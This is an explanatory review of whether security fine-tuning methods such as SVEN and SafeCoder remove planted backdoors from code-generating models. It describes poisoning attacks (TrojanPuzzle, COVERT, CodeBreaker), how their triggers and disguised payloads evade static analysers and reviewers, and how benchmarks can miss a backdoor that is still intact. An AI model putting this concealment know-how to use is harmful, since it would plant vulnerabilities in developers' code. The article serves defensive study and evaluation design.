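# Can security fine-tuning remove planted backdoors from code-generating models?

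## Planted triggers for vulnerable code, and what a remedy must achieve

Code-generating language models write code from a description in ordinary language or from the lines a programmer has already typed. Editor assistants such as GitHub Copilot run on them. Developers train these models largely on code that anyone can publish, so an attacker can slip tampered files into the training data and plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain feature, called the *trigger*. The trigger can be a phrase in a comment, a line of code or a style of formatting. The *payload* is the vulnerable code that the attacker wants the model to suggest. Researchers call this tampering *poisoning*, and they also use the term when an attacker fine-tunes a finished model and passes it on to others.

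A separate line of work, called *hardening*, trains models to write more secure code in general, without knowledge of any trigger. Examples include SVEN, which steers a model with a short learned prefix, and SafeCoder, which adds security examples to instruction training. Hardening addresses the insecure patterns that models learn from published code, a problem that exists without any attacker. It is much less clear whether hardening also removes a fault that someone planted on purpose.

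### How a code model writes, and what fine-tuning changes

A language model handles text as *tokens*, pieces about the size of a short word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely candidates, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole completion x₁ … xₙ after a prompt c is therefore a product of small steps:

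P(x₁ … xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights (its millions or billions of internal numbers) so that real code becomes more probable under this formula. The usual loss is the average of −log P over the tokens in the training files. This loss doesn't measure security, so a line scores well if programmers tend to write it in that place, even if it is insecure.

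Fine-tuning continues the same training procedure from the existing weights, using a smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples. Each update raises the probability of the tokens in those examples. It affects other prompts only because they run through the same weights. Companies fine-tune general models for their own work, and poisoned examples can enter the training data at this stage. Most hardening methods also use fine-tuning.

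This section's running example is a web function that two of the main attack papers share. A programmer has nearly finished a function that shows a user's profile page, using Flask, a Python framework for web applications. The function has read a username from the visitor's request and must place it in an HTML page. The safe ending calls Flask's `render_template`, which by default *escapes* the values it inserts, so that a browser treats them as plain text. The unsafe ending opens the same page file and passes it directly to the template engine with `jinja2.Template(...).render(...)`, which leaves escaping off. Both versions produce the same page for an ordinary username. But if an attacker supplies a script as the username, the unsafe version sends it to the browser as executable code, which can steal cookies. This weakness is called cross-site scripting and is listed as CWE-79 in the Common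 Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of software weakness.

The choice between the two endings depends on a few token probabilities, and a normal model favors the safe ending. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested the open model CodeGen on 40 unfinished functions of this sort before poisoning it, and it never wrote the unsafe call. They had found that call only seven times in 18,310 public repositories. A backdoor shifts these probabilities toward the unsafe ending when the prompt contains the trigger, and a well-made one leaves them unchanged otherwise.

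### Ordinary insecurity

Most vulnerable code from language models arises without an attacker. Models learn both good and bad security practices from public code, according to *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026), and the resulting flaws often sit in programs that otherwise work. An early study by Pearce and colleagues, cited in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), found weaknesses in 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote. Stronger models still write vulnerable code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that attacks from the benchmark BaxBench succeed against around half of the server programs that pass their functional tests. *SecureForge* (2026) found vulnerability rates above 13% even in frontier models that were told to write secure code and given a scanner's guidelines.

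Insecurity of this kind roughly reflects coding habits in the training data, and a large enough set of ordinary prompts will expose it. The template backdoor's unsafe call, by contrast, is rare in public code, and the unpoisoned model doesn't write it. Someone who tests a poisoned model without the trigger may run thousands of prompts and almost never see the call.

The distinction is sometimes unclear, because context can also sway a model that nobody is known to have poisoned. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and found vulnerable code in 19% of neutral cases. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports a higher rate when the prompt contained politically sensitive words. The rate reached 27% for an industrial control system "based in Tibet", according to a Lawfare commentary, which also suggests that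 CrowdStrike may have picked the most striking cases. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in normally trained models. Across 44 combinations of model, task and target output, they found "natural backdoors", ordinary identifiers that push a model toward a wrong answer because of chance correlations in clean data. These had a weaker effect than planted triggers, but they mean that a phrase that raises the rate of bad output doesn't prove poisoning unless testers have also tried it on a clean model and seen no such rise.

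### What each attack managed to hide

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) presented the first attack of this kind, against two code-completion systems. One of its payloads was ECB, an outdated encryption mode that leaks patterns because it turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of ciphertext. The attack could target a single software project by using text that recurs in its files as the trigger. In a GPT-2-based completion system, average confidence in ECB rose from 8.4% to 73.1% in the targeted files. In other files it fell from 7.7% to 0.3%, so an auditor without the trigger would have rated the poisoned model safer than the clean one. The drop occurred because the poison also taught the model the secure choice wherever the targeting text was absent.

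Schuster and colleagues hid the behaviour but left the poison visible in the training files as vulnerable code, which a static analyser (a program that scans source code for known bad patterns without running it) can find. Aghakhani and colleagues confirmed this on the template example, where a single scanner rule caught every poisoned file. They then showed two ways around the scanner. Their COVERT attack puts the poison in comments and documentation strings, which analysers usually skip. TrojanPuzzle, the attack their paper is named after, also leaves a telltale part of the payload out of the training data, so a defender can't find the complete payload by searching the data. The poisoned model later supplies the missing part from words in the programmer's own file.

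Hiding the poison this way made the attack slightly less effective with COVERT and about half as effective with TrojanPuzzle. With 160 poisoned files among 80,000, the plain attack produced the payload at least once in ten suggestions for 41.88% of test prompts, averaged over four weaknesses and three passes through the data. COVERT reached 41.25% and TrojanPuzzle 20.42%. The template payload was the hardest of the four to plant, which Aghakhani and colleagues attribute to its rarity. More worrying for a defender, doubling the training set with only clean data lowered the three rates only slightly, to 36.25%, 34.79% and 20.0%.

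*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CodeBreaker, an attack that disguises the vulnerability itself. GPT-4 rewrites the payload until detection tools stop flagging it, but the code remains vulnerable. For the template example, one version passed five static analysers, and a more heavily disguised version also passed review by GPT-4. Scanning fails to catch such a payload in either the training data or the model's suggestions. Human review did no better in a small trial. All ten programmers who used the poisoned assistant, six of whom had security experience, ended up with a planted vulnerability in their code.

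The form of the trigger matters at least as much for hardening as the disguise of the payload. In code completion, the victim has to supply the trigger unknowingly, so an attacker picks text that the victim's files already contain, such as a licence notice or an import line. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) builds its attacks around this point. Yan and colleagues compared several triggers on the template task. When the trigger was a distinctive comment, one version of CodeBreaker gave 178 vulnerable suggestions out of 400 with the comment in place and 2 out of 400 without it, after one pass through the data. When the trigger was an everyday Flask import, the same attack gave 157 with it and 32 without. The backdoor was also activating in normal use, presumably because the model had trouble distinguishing the trigger from regular code.

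At the far end of that scale, the coding task itself is the trigger. The later version of TrojanPuzzle uses no special phrase, and the payload appears whenever a Flask function is about to render a template. Hardening data that cover CWE-79 could easily include that situation and correct it directly, but they will almost never include an attacker's odd comment. Success against a contextual trigger is therefore weak evidence that a remedy would work against a phrase, and a fair test has to state which kind of trigger it used.

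### What a fair test compares

The *triggered rate*, which much of the literature calls the attack success rate, is the share of completions that are vulnerable when the prompt contains the trigger. The *untriggered rate* is the same share for prompts without the trigger. A test of hardening needs both rates for the clean model, the poisoned model, and the poisoned model after hardening. It should use prompts that were not used in the poisoning, each in two versions that differ only in the trigger.

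Rubel and colleagues report real values for the first four of those six numbers. They took 120 unfinished files in which a program was about to send a stored file to a user, a point where the wrong function lets an attacker read files outside the intended folder (CWE-22). They drew ten completions for each file with the trigger and ten without. The clean model's rate of vulnerable completions was 5% without the trigger and 3% with it, so the trigger did no harm by itself. The poisoned model's rate rose from 5% to 66%, which shows that it had a backdoor.

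With a tenth as much poisoned data, the poisoned model's rate of vulnerable code was 12% without the trigger and 13% with it. Poisoning had made the model worse in general but had not linked vulnerable code to the trigger. Anyone who compared only the triggered rates, 3% for the clean model and 13% for the poisoned one, could have reported a backdoor that didn't exist and then credited a remedy with removing it.

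The opposite mistake is easier to make and more dangerous. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts for functions like the profile page, and 20 of them happen to contain the trigger. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Untriggered rate | Triggered rate | Vulnerable programs in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20% | 20% | 200 |
| Poisoned | 20% | 90% | 214 |
| Poisoned, then hardened: backdoor intact | 5% | 85% | 66 |
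| Poisoned, then hardened: backdoor gone | 5% | 5% | 50 |

In the third row, hardening cuts the number of vulnerable programs from 214 to 66, well below the clean model's 200, which is an excellent result by the usual measure. But the attack is almost as effective as before, since a victim whose file contains the trigger still gets the payload 85 times in 100. The totals would not reveal the backdoor, because the difference between 66 and 50 is small enough to pass for chance. Security benchmarks normally contain no triggered prompts, and on such a benchmark the two hardened models would look identical.

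Real outcomes may well fall in between, for example with a triggered rate of 40%. Putting the clean model through the same hardening helps interpret this number. If the hardened clean model also writes the unsafe call 40% of the time, the method is poor at CWE-79 and the backdoor is not the cause. If it does so 5% of the time, the other 35 points are what remains of the backdoor. A second control is a poisoned model that receives the same amount of further training with no security content, because training can weaken a backdoor for reasons unrelated to security. In the CWE-22 trial of Aghakhani and colleagues, the plain attack's success fell from 72.5% of prompts after two passes through the data to 45% after ten, even though the poison stayed in the data throughout.

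The counting method can also change the result considerably. Some papers report the share of all completions that are vulnerable, while others report the share of prompts that yield at least one vulnerable completion in ten. Both measures are valid, but figures from one should not be compared with figures from the other. In the CodeBreaker run with the comment trigger, 44.5% of completions were vulnerable (178 of 400), but 62.5% of prompts (25 of 40) yielded at least one vulnerable completion. If each completion were vulnerable independently with probability p, the chance of at least one in ten would be 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. A remedy that cut p from 40% to 5% would then lower the per-prompt figure only from about 99% to about 40%.

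Automatic scanners are also an unreliable way to decide which programs are vulnerable. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports that in SecurityEval's own evaluation of code from GitHub Copilot, the analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, while manual review found it in 73.84%. CodeBreaker payloads are designed to evade such tools, so a scanner could report a triggered rate near zero for a model whose backdoor works perfectly. Testers who planted the payload themselves can easily avoid this problem by searching directly for the payload and its disguised variants. They also need to check that the code works, because a model that answers every prompt with an empty function would score as perfectly secure.

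The remaining question is whether hardening carries over to prompts that contain the trigger. In the template example, hardening trains the model to end functions like this one with `render_template`. The model already learned much the same from the poisoned data, with an exception for triggered prompts. If hardening also overrides that exception, the triggered rate should fall to that of a clean model given the same hardening. If it only improves behaviour on prompts like those in its own training data, the untriggered rate will drop but the planted link between the trigger and the vulnerable code will remain.

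## How SVEN steers a frozen model with a learned prefix

Whether hardening can override a planted backdoor depends partly on what it changes inside the model. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) presents SVEN, a small add-on that leaves all of the code model's weights unchanged. It consists of two *prefixes*, short sequences of learned vectors placed before the prompt. One makes secure code more likely, and the other makes vulnerable code more likely. To harden the model, a user attaches the secure prefix to every prompt. The vulnerable prefix provides a contrast during training, and testers can also use it to see how insecure a model could become.

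### How a prefix acts on the model

Code models of this kind are transformers. For each token a transformer reads, every layer stores two vectors, a *key* and a *value*. When the next token arrives, the layer compares it with all the stored keys, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. This operation, called *attention*, lets earlier text influence later text.

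The store is normally empty before the first token. *Prefix-tuning*, introduced by Li and Liang (2021), fills it in advance with learned keys and values at every layer, as though the model had already read a few tokens. These "virtual tokens" don't correspond to any real text. Training adjusts their keys and values as it would normally adjust weights. In their experiments, Li and Liang trained only about 0.1% as many numbers as full fine-tuning would, but matched its results on describing data tables and came slightly below it on summarising articles.

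Each SVEN prefix for CodeGen-2.7B, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, is only eight positions long. Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev also tried to steer the model with a plain comment, "The following code is secure", but it had no effect on security.

The effect on a single attention step is simple to write down. Let t be the step's output without a prefix, v the value vector of a one-position prefix, and a the share of attention that the prefix attracts. The new output is

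(1 − a) · t + a · v

The prefix takes the same fraction of attention away from every real token, so the tokens' weights relative to each other don't change. If the model gave 60% of its attention to one earlier token and 30% to another, and the prefix attracts 20%, the two tokens now get 48% and 24%. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) derives this result and concludes that a prefix can draw out or combine skills a model already has but may fail to teach it a new one. In one experiment, a small transformer had learned to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort them in descending order, but a prefix could not.

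The result is exact only where the layer's input stays the same, as it does in the first layer. Later layers receive input that the prefix has already altered, so their attention can shift in more complicated ways. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found large shifts of this kind in deep models, but still found prefix-tuning weaker than LoRA (low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices in place of all the weights). They attribute this to dilution. When the input is long compared with the prefix, a becomes small and the prefix loses influence. Their benchmarks didn't cover code security, but dilution could matter for SVEN, because an editor assistant may read hundreds of lines before making a suggestion, while the test prompts that He and Vechev print are only a few lines long.

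### Training on security fixes

SVEN learns from pairs of functions, one from before a security fix and one from after it. He and Vechev illustrate this with a real fix for cross-site scripting, the same weakness as in the profile-page example. The vulnerable version is:

```python
async def html_content(self):
    content = await self.content
    return markdown(content) if content else ''
```

Here `self.content` may come from an untrusted user. The fix changes only the second line:

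```python
    content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)
```

The call to `markupsafe.escape` adds the missing escaping. He and Vechev assume that the changed code determines whether a function is secure and that the rest is neutral. They mark the changed tokens with a *mask*, where mₜ = 1 if the token at position t belongs to the change and mₜ = 0 otherwise.

For the secure version, the mask marks only the changed characters, here `markupsafe.escape(` and the closing bracket. The same rule would mark nothing in the vulnerable version, because the fix only added text, and there would be nothing to train the vulnerable prefix on, so He and Vechev mark the whole changed line in vulnerable programs. This combination worked better than using either rule for both versions or marking every token.

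Each function trains the prefix that matches its label, secure or vulnerable. Let P_own(xₜ) be the probability of token xₜ, given the tokens before it, when the matching prefix is attached. Let P_opp(xₜ) be its probability with the opposite prefix, and P_orig(xₜ) its probability with no prefix. The first loss raises the probability of the changed code under the matching prefix:

L_LM = − Σₜ mₜ log P_own(xₜ)

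This is the usual next-token loss, counted only where the mask is 1. (It differs from the "masked language modelling" used to train models such as BERT, which fill in words hidden from them. Here the mask hides nothing.) The second loss contrasts the two prefixes on the same tokens:

L_CT = − Σₜ mₜ log [ P_own(xₜ) / (P_own(xₜ) + P_opp(xₜ)) ]

It falls when the matching prefix makes a changed token more likely than the opposite prefix does. The third loss covers the unchanged tokens and keeps the model's predictions there close to the original ones:

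L_KL = Σₜ (1 − mₜ) KLₜ, where KLₜ = Σᵥ P_own(v) log [ P_own(v) / P_orig(v) ]

The inner sum runs over every token v that could come at position t. KLₜ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Training minimises a weighted total:

L = L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL

He and Vechev set w_CT to 4 for every model and w_KL to 1.6 for CodeGen-2.7B, a compromise between security and working code. Training changes only the prefixes and took about an hour for this model.

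An example with invented probabilities shows how the losses affect the `markupsafe.escape` pair. In the secure version, the first token of `markupsafe` comes just after `content = `. Suppose that early in training this token has a probability of 10% with the secure prefix and 5% with the vulnerable one. It contributes −ln 0.10 = 2.30 to L_LM, and its contribution to L_CT is −ln(0.10/0.15) = 0.41, or 1.62 after weighting. If training moves the probabilities to 80% and 2%, the weighted total for this token drops from 3.92 to 0.32.

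Both terms are necessary. With L_CT alone, probabilities of 1% and 0.01% would score almost perfectly because the first is a hundred times the second, yet the model would hardly ever write the escape call. L_LM prevents this by rewarding a high absolute probability.

For the vulnerable version of the function, the prefixes swap roles. L_LM trains the vulnerable prefix to make the model write `content = await self.content`, while L_CT makes that line less likely under the secure prefix. The secure prefix is therefore trained on both versions of the function.

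The `return` line is the same in both versions, so only L_KL applies there. Suppose that after `return`, the original model gives 50% probability to `markdown` and 50% to one other token. If the prefix changes this to 70% and 30%, KLₜ is about 0.08, and training pushes the probabilities back toward 50–50. L_KL penalizes the change whether or not the original prediction was good.

### Security results in 2023

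The training and validation data contained 1,606 functions (803 pairs), with 760 in Python and 846 in C or C++. They covered nine CWEs, all from a 2022 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. SQL injection had the most examples, with 408 functions, while cross-site scripting had 100. He and Vechev started from three existing collections of fixes and checked the relevant ones by hand, because many were mislabelled or mixed with other edits. One supposed fix for a file-access flaw only changed a folder's name. When they skipped the manual checks and trained on about 19 times as many pairs, the prefixes controlled security less effectively and the generated code worked less often.

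*Large Language Models for Code: Security Hardening and Adversarial Testing* tests the prefixes on 18 unfinished programs, two for each weakness. For each program, it draws 25 completions and discards duplicates and any code that fails to compile or parse. It then runs the static analyser CodeQL with a query written for the weakness. The *security rate* is the share of the remaining completions in which CodeQL does not find the weakness, averaged over ten repetitions. The paper also runs similar tests on weaknesses absent from the training data. The table gives the results for CodeGen-2.7B.

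| Weaknesses tested | No prefix | Secure prefix | Vulnerable prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 CWEs in the training data | 59.1% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| 4 CWEs absent from training | 53.4% | 77.1% | 44.7% |
| 13 further CWEs absent from training | 49.1% | 57.3% | 44.8% |

The secure prefix also raised security rates above 85% on the smaller and larger versions of CodeGen. At the time, these results showed that a very small add-on could greatly reduce ordinary security flaws while only slightly lowering scores on a standard test of whether code works. They are now mainly of historical interest because CodeGen is far weaker than current code models.

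One test prompt resembles the profile-page example. It asks for a Jinja2 template environment, which is safe only if the program turns on escaping. Without a prefix, CodeGen-2.7B produced an average of 12.5 valid programs per run, of which 1.6 were secure. With the secure prefix, it produced an average of 10.9, of which 10.7 were secure. A prefix can therefore reverse a strong tendency to write unescaped templates, at least when that tendency comes from ordinary training data.

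The gains were uneven. On one prompt, where the program must check that a memory allocation succeeded, the rate rose from zero to only about 48%. On another, where the program must not use memory after releasing it, the secure prefix lowered the rate by 11.3 percentage points.

CodeQL may also overstate how secure SVEN's output is. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) manually checked a small sample of SVEN's output on Mistral, a newer model, and found that CodeQL had missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. But their tasks were much more varied than those of He and Vechev, who chose prompts on which CodeQL could check for one known weakness, so CodeQL's error rate was probably lower in the original evaluation.

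### Unseen weaknesses and reworded prompts

He and Vechev's tests on unseen CWEs are their closest check on whether hardening affects behaviour outside its training data. The average gain was 23.7 points on the first group of four CWEs (buffer overflow, unsafe loading of outside data, wrong file permissions and passwords written into the code) and 8.2 points on the 13 further CWEs. Most of the smaller gain came from a few prompts. They report clear improvement on 5 of the 17 and little change on the rest.

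One success suggests how this transfer works. For a prompt about loading a YAML file (a text format for settings and data), the secure prefix made the model more likely to call `yaml.safe_load` instead of the unsafe `yaml.load`. The training data contained no call to `safe_load`, but He and Vechev think the prefix probably learned from other functions in the data whose names begin with `safe_`. If they are right, the prefix learned a preference for such names, which helps only where the secure option has a recognisable name. On one of the file-permission prompts, the secure prefix lowered the security rate by 19.9 points.

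He and Vechev also tested how well the prefix works when a prompt changes. They tried 16 variants of one SQL injection prompt, which asks for a function that removes an email address from all subscriptions. Some variants rephrased the comments, introduced spelling mistakes or replaced spaces with tabs. Others switched to a different database library or added an insecure database function above the prompt. Without a prefix, CodeGen's security rate varied considerably between variants. With the secure prefix it was 100% on all of them, and with the vulnerable prefix it never exceeded 1.6%.

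This was a favourable case, since SQL injection made up a quarter of the training data and the secure prefix already scored 100% on the original prompt. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) later tested the prefixes that He and Vechev released on more weaknesses. They measured a security rate of 93.7% on CodeGen-2.7B with the usual prompts. The rate fell by about 9 points when they rewrote the comments as a beginner's informal questions, and by about 13 points when they inverted security advice, for example from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation".

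The second change asks for insecure code, so it isn't a benign rewording. The first change is benign, and it shows that the 100% result doesn't extend to all prompts. The prompt's text can partly offset the prefix even when nobody has poisoned the model to respond to that text.

### What SVEN leaves in place

In the SVEN paper, He and Vechev discuss poisoning as an alternative to their vulnerable prefix, not as a problem for the secure prefix to solve. They list four differences between SVEN and the poisoning attack by Schuster and colleagues. SVEN can make a model more secure as well as less secure. Schuster and colleagues did not report whether their poisoned models still wrote working code. Poisoning requires an attacker to interfere with training, while SVEN acts on a model that is already trained. The earlier attack targeted individual cryptographic settings in smaller models, while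 He and Vechev covered many weaknesses in more capable ones.

The third difference is smaller than it sounds, because Schuster and colleagues also poisoned finished models by fine-tuning them, and SVEN needs access to a model's internals to train its prefixes. He and Vechev warn that someone could build the vulnerable prefix into an open model and redistribute it, much as a poisoner would. Their list of differences omits the trigger, which matters most for detection. Unlike a backdoor, the vulnerable prefix acts on every prompt, so an ordinary security test would reveal the fall from 59.1% to 36.8%.

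He and Vechev did not test the secure prefix on a poisoned model. If a developer unknowingly used SVEN on one, the weights that link the trigger to the payload would stay exactly as the attacker left them, because SVEN trains only the prefix. The prefix could counteract those weights only while the model is running, by influencing the computation at each layer.

The KL term would also use the poisoned model as its reference, because P_orig comes from whatever model the developer started with. Where the training code is unchanged, the prefix would learn to preserve that model's predictions, including any the poisoning had altered. A clean model could be the reference instead, but a developer who had one would have little reason to repair the poisoned copy.

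SVEN's protection lasts only while the prefix is attached. He and Vechev present it as an advantage that users can add or remove a prefix without altering the model. But if the model is poisoned, removing the prefix fully restores the backdoor, and anyone who copies the weights without the prefix file also gets the active backdoor.

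## How SafeCoder builds security into instruction tuning

Unlike SVEN, SafeCoder changes a poisoned model's weights, so it might alter the planted link itself. SafeCoder works during *instruction tuning*, when developers fine-tune a *base model*, which was trained only to continue text, on instructions paired with good answers. This turns the model into an assistant that follows requests.

Ordinary instruction tuning does little to make generated code secure. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) found that four assistants wrote secure code in only about 60% of cases. Asking for security in the prompt helped a little. For the instruction-tuned CodeLlama, a general request raised the security rate from 63.1% to 64.9%, and naming the exact weakness raised it to 70.6%. He, Vero and colleagues therefore added security examples to the instruction data.

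### Two losses for each pair of programs

Each security example has three parts: an instruction, a secure program that carries it out, and a vulnerable program that does the same job. In the paper's own illustration, the instruction asks for a Python function that generates an RSA key, which programs use for encryption and digital signatures. Such a key should have at least 2,048 bits. A shorter one counts as CWE-326, inadequate encryption strength. The secure program contains this line:

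```python
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)
```

The vulnerable program is identical except for `bits=1024`. The instruction doesn't mention key length, so the model has to learn the safe choice without a hint.

A standard Python tool compares the two programs and finds the tokens that differ. As in SVEN, a mask marks these tokens, which in this example are only the two numbers. Most real pairs differ in more complicated ways, and on average the changes cover about 9% of a program's tokens.

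Let i be the instruction, s the secure program with mask mˢ, and v the vulnerable program with mask mᵛ. SafeCoder adds two losses:

L_sec = − Σₜ mˢₜ log P(sₜ | i, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

L_vul = − Σₜ mᵛₜ log [ 1 − P(vₜ | i, v₁ … vₜ₋₁) ]

L_sec is the usual next-token loss, restricted to the marked tokens. L_vul is an *unlikelihood loss*, which Welleck and colleagues introduced for text generation in 2020. It is close to zero when the model assigns the marked token a low probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches 1. SVEN's contrastive loss compares two prefixes, but SafeCoder trains a single model and has no insecure version to compare it with.

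In an invented example where each number is a single token, the model gives 1024 a probability of 60% and 2048 a probability of 30% after `bits=`. Then L_sec is −ln 0.30 = 1.20 and L_vul is −ln(1 − 0.60) = 0.92, for a total of 2.12. If training moves the probabilities to 5% and 90%, the total drops to 0.16. L_vul would fall by the same amount if the probability went to 512, an even weaker key, but L_sec falls only if 2048 becomes more likely.

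The strength of the correction depends on the probabilities the model already assigns. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token a raw score. The gradient of L_vul with respect to the vulnerable token's score is p, that token's current probability. In the example, the gradient is 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.1%, it is only 0.001. For the secure token, the gradient's size is 1 minus that token's probability, so it also approaches zero once the model reliably makes the secure choice.

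A model with a well-planted backdoor already makes the secure choice when the trigger is absent. On an untriggered prompt for the profile page, it would give the unsafe template call a probability near zero, so both losses would change the model little.

The mask also has a smaller gap when a fix only adds code. Because SafeCoder doesn't mark the whole changed line in vulnerable programs, as SVEN does, L_vul is zero in these cases and only L_sec trains the model on the fix.

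### One training run for two kinds of data

SafeCoder mixes the security examples with an ordinary instruction dataset: 33,000 programming exercises for coding models, or 18,000 real conversations with chatbots for general-purpose ones. At each step, training draws an example at random from the mixture. If it is an ordinary example with answer o, the loss covers every token:

L_std = − Σₜ log P(oₜ | i, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

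For a security example, the loss is L_sec + L_vul. Ordinary examples outnumber security examples 5 to 1 or 12 to 1, depending on the type of model. Some combinations of weakness and programming language have very few examples, so He and colleagues duplicate those examples until each combination has at least 20 (40 for general-purpose models). On StarCoder-1B, a small coding model, this duplication raised the average security rate and made it vary less between training runs.

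SVEN uses a KL term to keep the model close to its original, possibly poisoned, predictions. SafeCoder instead preserves general ability by training on ordinary examples from outside the model, so nothing in its losses explicitly protects the poisoned model's behaviour.

SafeCoder also makes lasting changes to a model's weights. He and colleagues updated every weight in the models with up to three billion parameters. For the seven-billion-parameter models they used LoRA, which adds small matrices that a developer can merge into the model. If the matrices are kept in a separate file, however, running the model without them restores any backdoor they had suppressed, just as running a model without SVEN's prefix does.

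### From 145 million commits to 465 pairs

SafeCoder keeps SVEN's manually checked pairs, which cover nine weaknesses, and adds new ones collected automatically from public *commits*, the saved changes to projects on GitHub. A lightweight filter first searches the commit messages for words associated with each weakness. It also drops any commit that changes more than 40 lines or more than two files, since large edits usually do more than fix a flaw. The filter cut over 145 million commits to about 150,000.

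CodeQL then scans the project before and after each remaining commit. A commit counts as a fix if CodeQL reports a given type of weakness before it and none of that type afterwards. CodeQL could process only about 25,000 of the projects, mostly because others depended on libraries it couldn't find, and 1,211 commits qualified as fixes. Two weaknesses dominated, so He and colleagues trimmed the set to 465 pairs covering 23 CWEs and six languages. They told GPT-4 to write an instruction for each pair and leave out anything about security. Adding SVEN's 803 pairs brought the total to 1,268, covering 25 CWEs.

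Cross-site scripting is the largest group among the new pairs, with 76, 11 of them in Python. These pairs help with the profile-page example in general, but the particular unsafe template call is rare in public code, so commits that remove it must be rare too.

Relying on CodeQL creates a more basic problem when the goal is to repair a poisoned model. If CodeQL doesn't detect a vulnerability, it reports nothing in the code before the fix, and the commit never enters the dataset. Yan and colleagues designed the CodeBreaker payloads to pass such tools. Even if many programmers had removed one of these payloads from their code, this pipeline would collect none of their fixes.

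CodeQL also grades the finished models, so training could teach them to satisfy CodeQL without making the code safer. How much this inflates the results depends on the test. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran CodeQL on programs for CWEval, a benchmark that checks security by executing code. CodeQL classified only 56.7% of cases correctly and missed two thirds of the vulnerable ones. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared CodeQL with manual inspection on 40 programs, and the two agreed on 37. That paper's CodeQL rules included 12 written for specific test prompts, which probably explains much of the difference.

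SafeCoder's evaluation is closer to the favourable case because its prompts have one known weakness each, and many are adapted from examples in CodeQL's own repository. The large gains are therefore probably real on those prompts, but they are a poor guide to results on code that CodeQL wasn't set up to check.

### Large gains on familiar weaknesses

He and colleagues tested six models on 60 coding tasks, 18 of them from the SVEN paper. They drew 100 programs per task and measured the security rate with CodeQL, much as in the SVEN tests. The table gives the results.

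| Model | Base model | Ordinary instruction tuning | With SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% |

These models are several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Still, they show that training on about a thousand security pairs could substantially change the code a model writes, and He and colleagues measured little loss in its ability to write working code. On StarCoder-1B, the security rate for cross-site scripting tasks in JavaScript and Go rose from 0% to 100%.

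To find out which parts of the method mattered, He and colleagues removed them one at a time. Without the unlikelihood loss, the security rate was 87.0% for StarCoder-1B and 79.0% for Phi-2. Without the masks, so that training covered whole programs, it was about 80% for both. Removing the newly collected data and training on SVEN's pairs alone lowered the rates most, to 74.1% for StarCoder-1B and 69.2% for Phi-2. Phi-2 did no better than it had with ordinary instruction tuning.

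That last result suggests that SafeCoder mostly teaches specific fixes rather than a general preference for security. A test on 15 Python tasks with weaknesses absent from the training data also supports this. SafeCoder lowered StarCoder-1B's security rate from 61.4% to 57.4%, while CodeLlama-7B (49.3% to 50.4%) and Phi-2 (63.3% to 62.8%) barely changed. Only Mistral-7B improved clearly, from 57.7% to 67.4%. He and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't generalise strongly to other CWEs.

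Even a weakness in the training data can escape correction when the setting changes. RSA key length is a good example, because the rule is the same in every language. Among the 465 new pairs, CWE-326 has three examples in Python, three in Go and one in Java. These are the security rates for StarCoder-1B:

| RSA task | Ordinary instruction tuning | With SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 83% | 100% |
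| Go | 54% | 24% |
| Java | 0% | 0% |

The rate also fell from 81% to 5% on a task about SQL queries in Go, and from 97% to 3% on one about hashing passwords in Python. StarCoder-1B scored above 90% on both tasks when trained on SVEN's pairs alone, so the new data may have caused the drops, though He and colleagues don't explain them. A model can thus average above 90% and still have become much worse on individual tasks. A task that contains an attacker's trigger could easily be another exception.

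Newer models show the same dependence on familiar data. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* compares several hardening methods on CyberNative, a benchmark whose prompts sometimes ask outright for dangerous functions. Four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models trained with SafeCoder's own data wrote safe code about 43% of the time on average, compared with 33.9% when the models were only asked for secure code. Plain LoRA fine-tuning reached 67.8%, but it used training examples from CyberNative itself.

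### Downloaded models fall outside SafeCoder's scope

He and colleagues state two limits that are important here. SafeCoder doesn't handle base models that people use directly for code completion, or models that have already been instruction-tuned and need repair.

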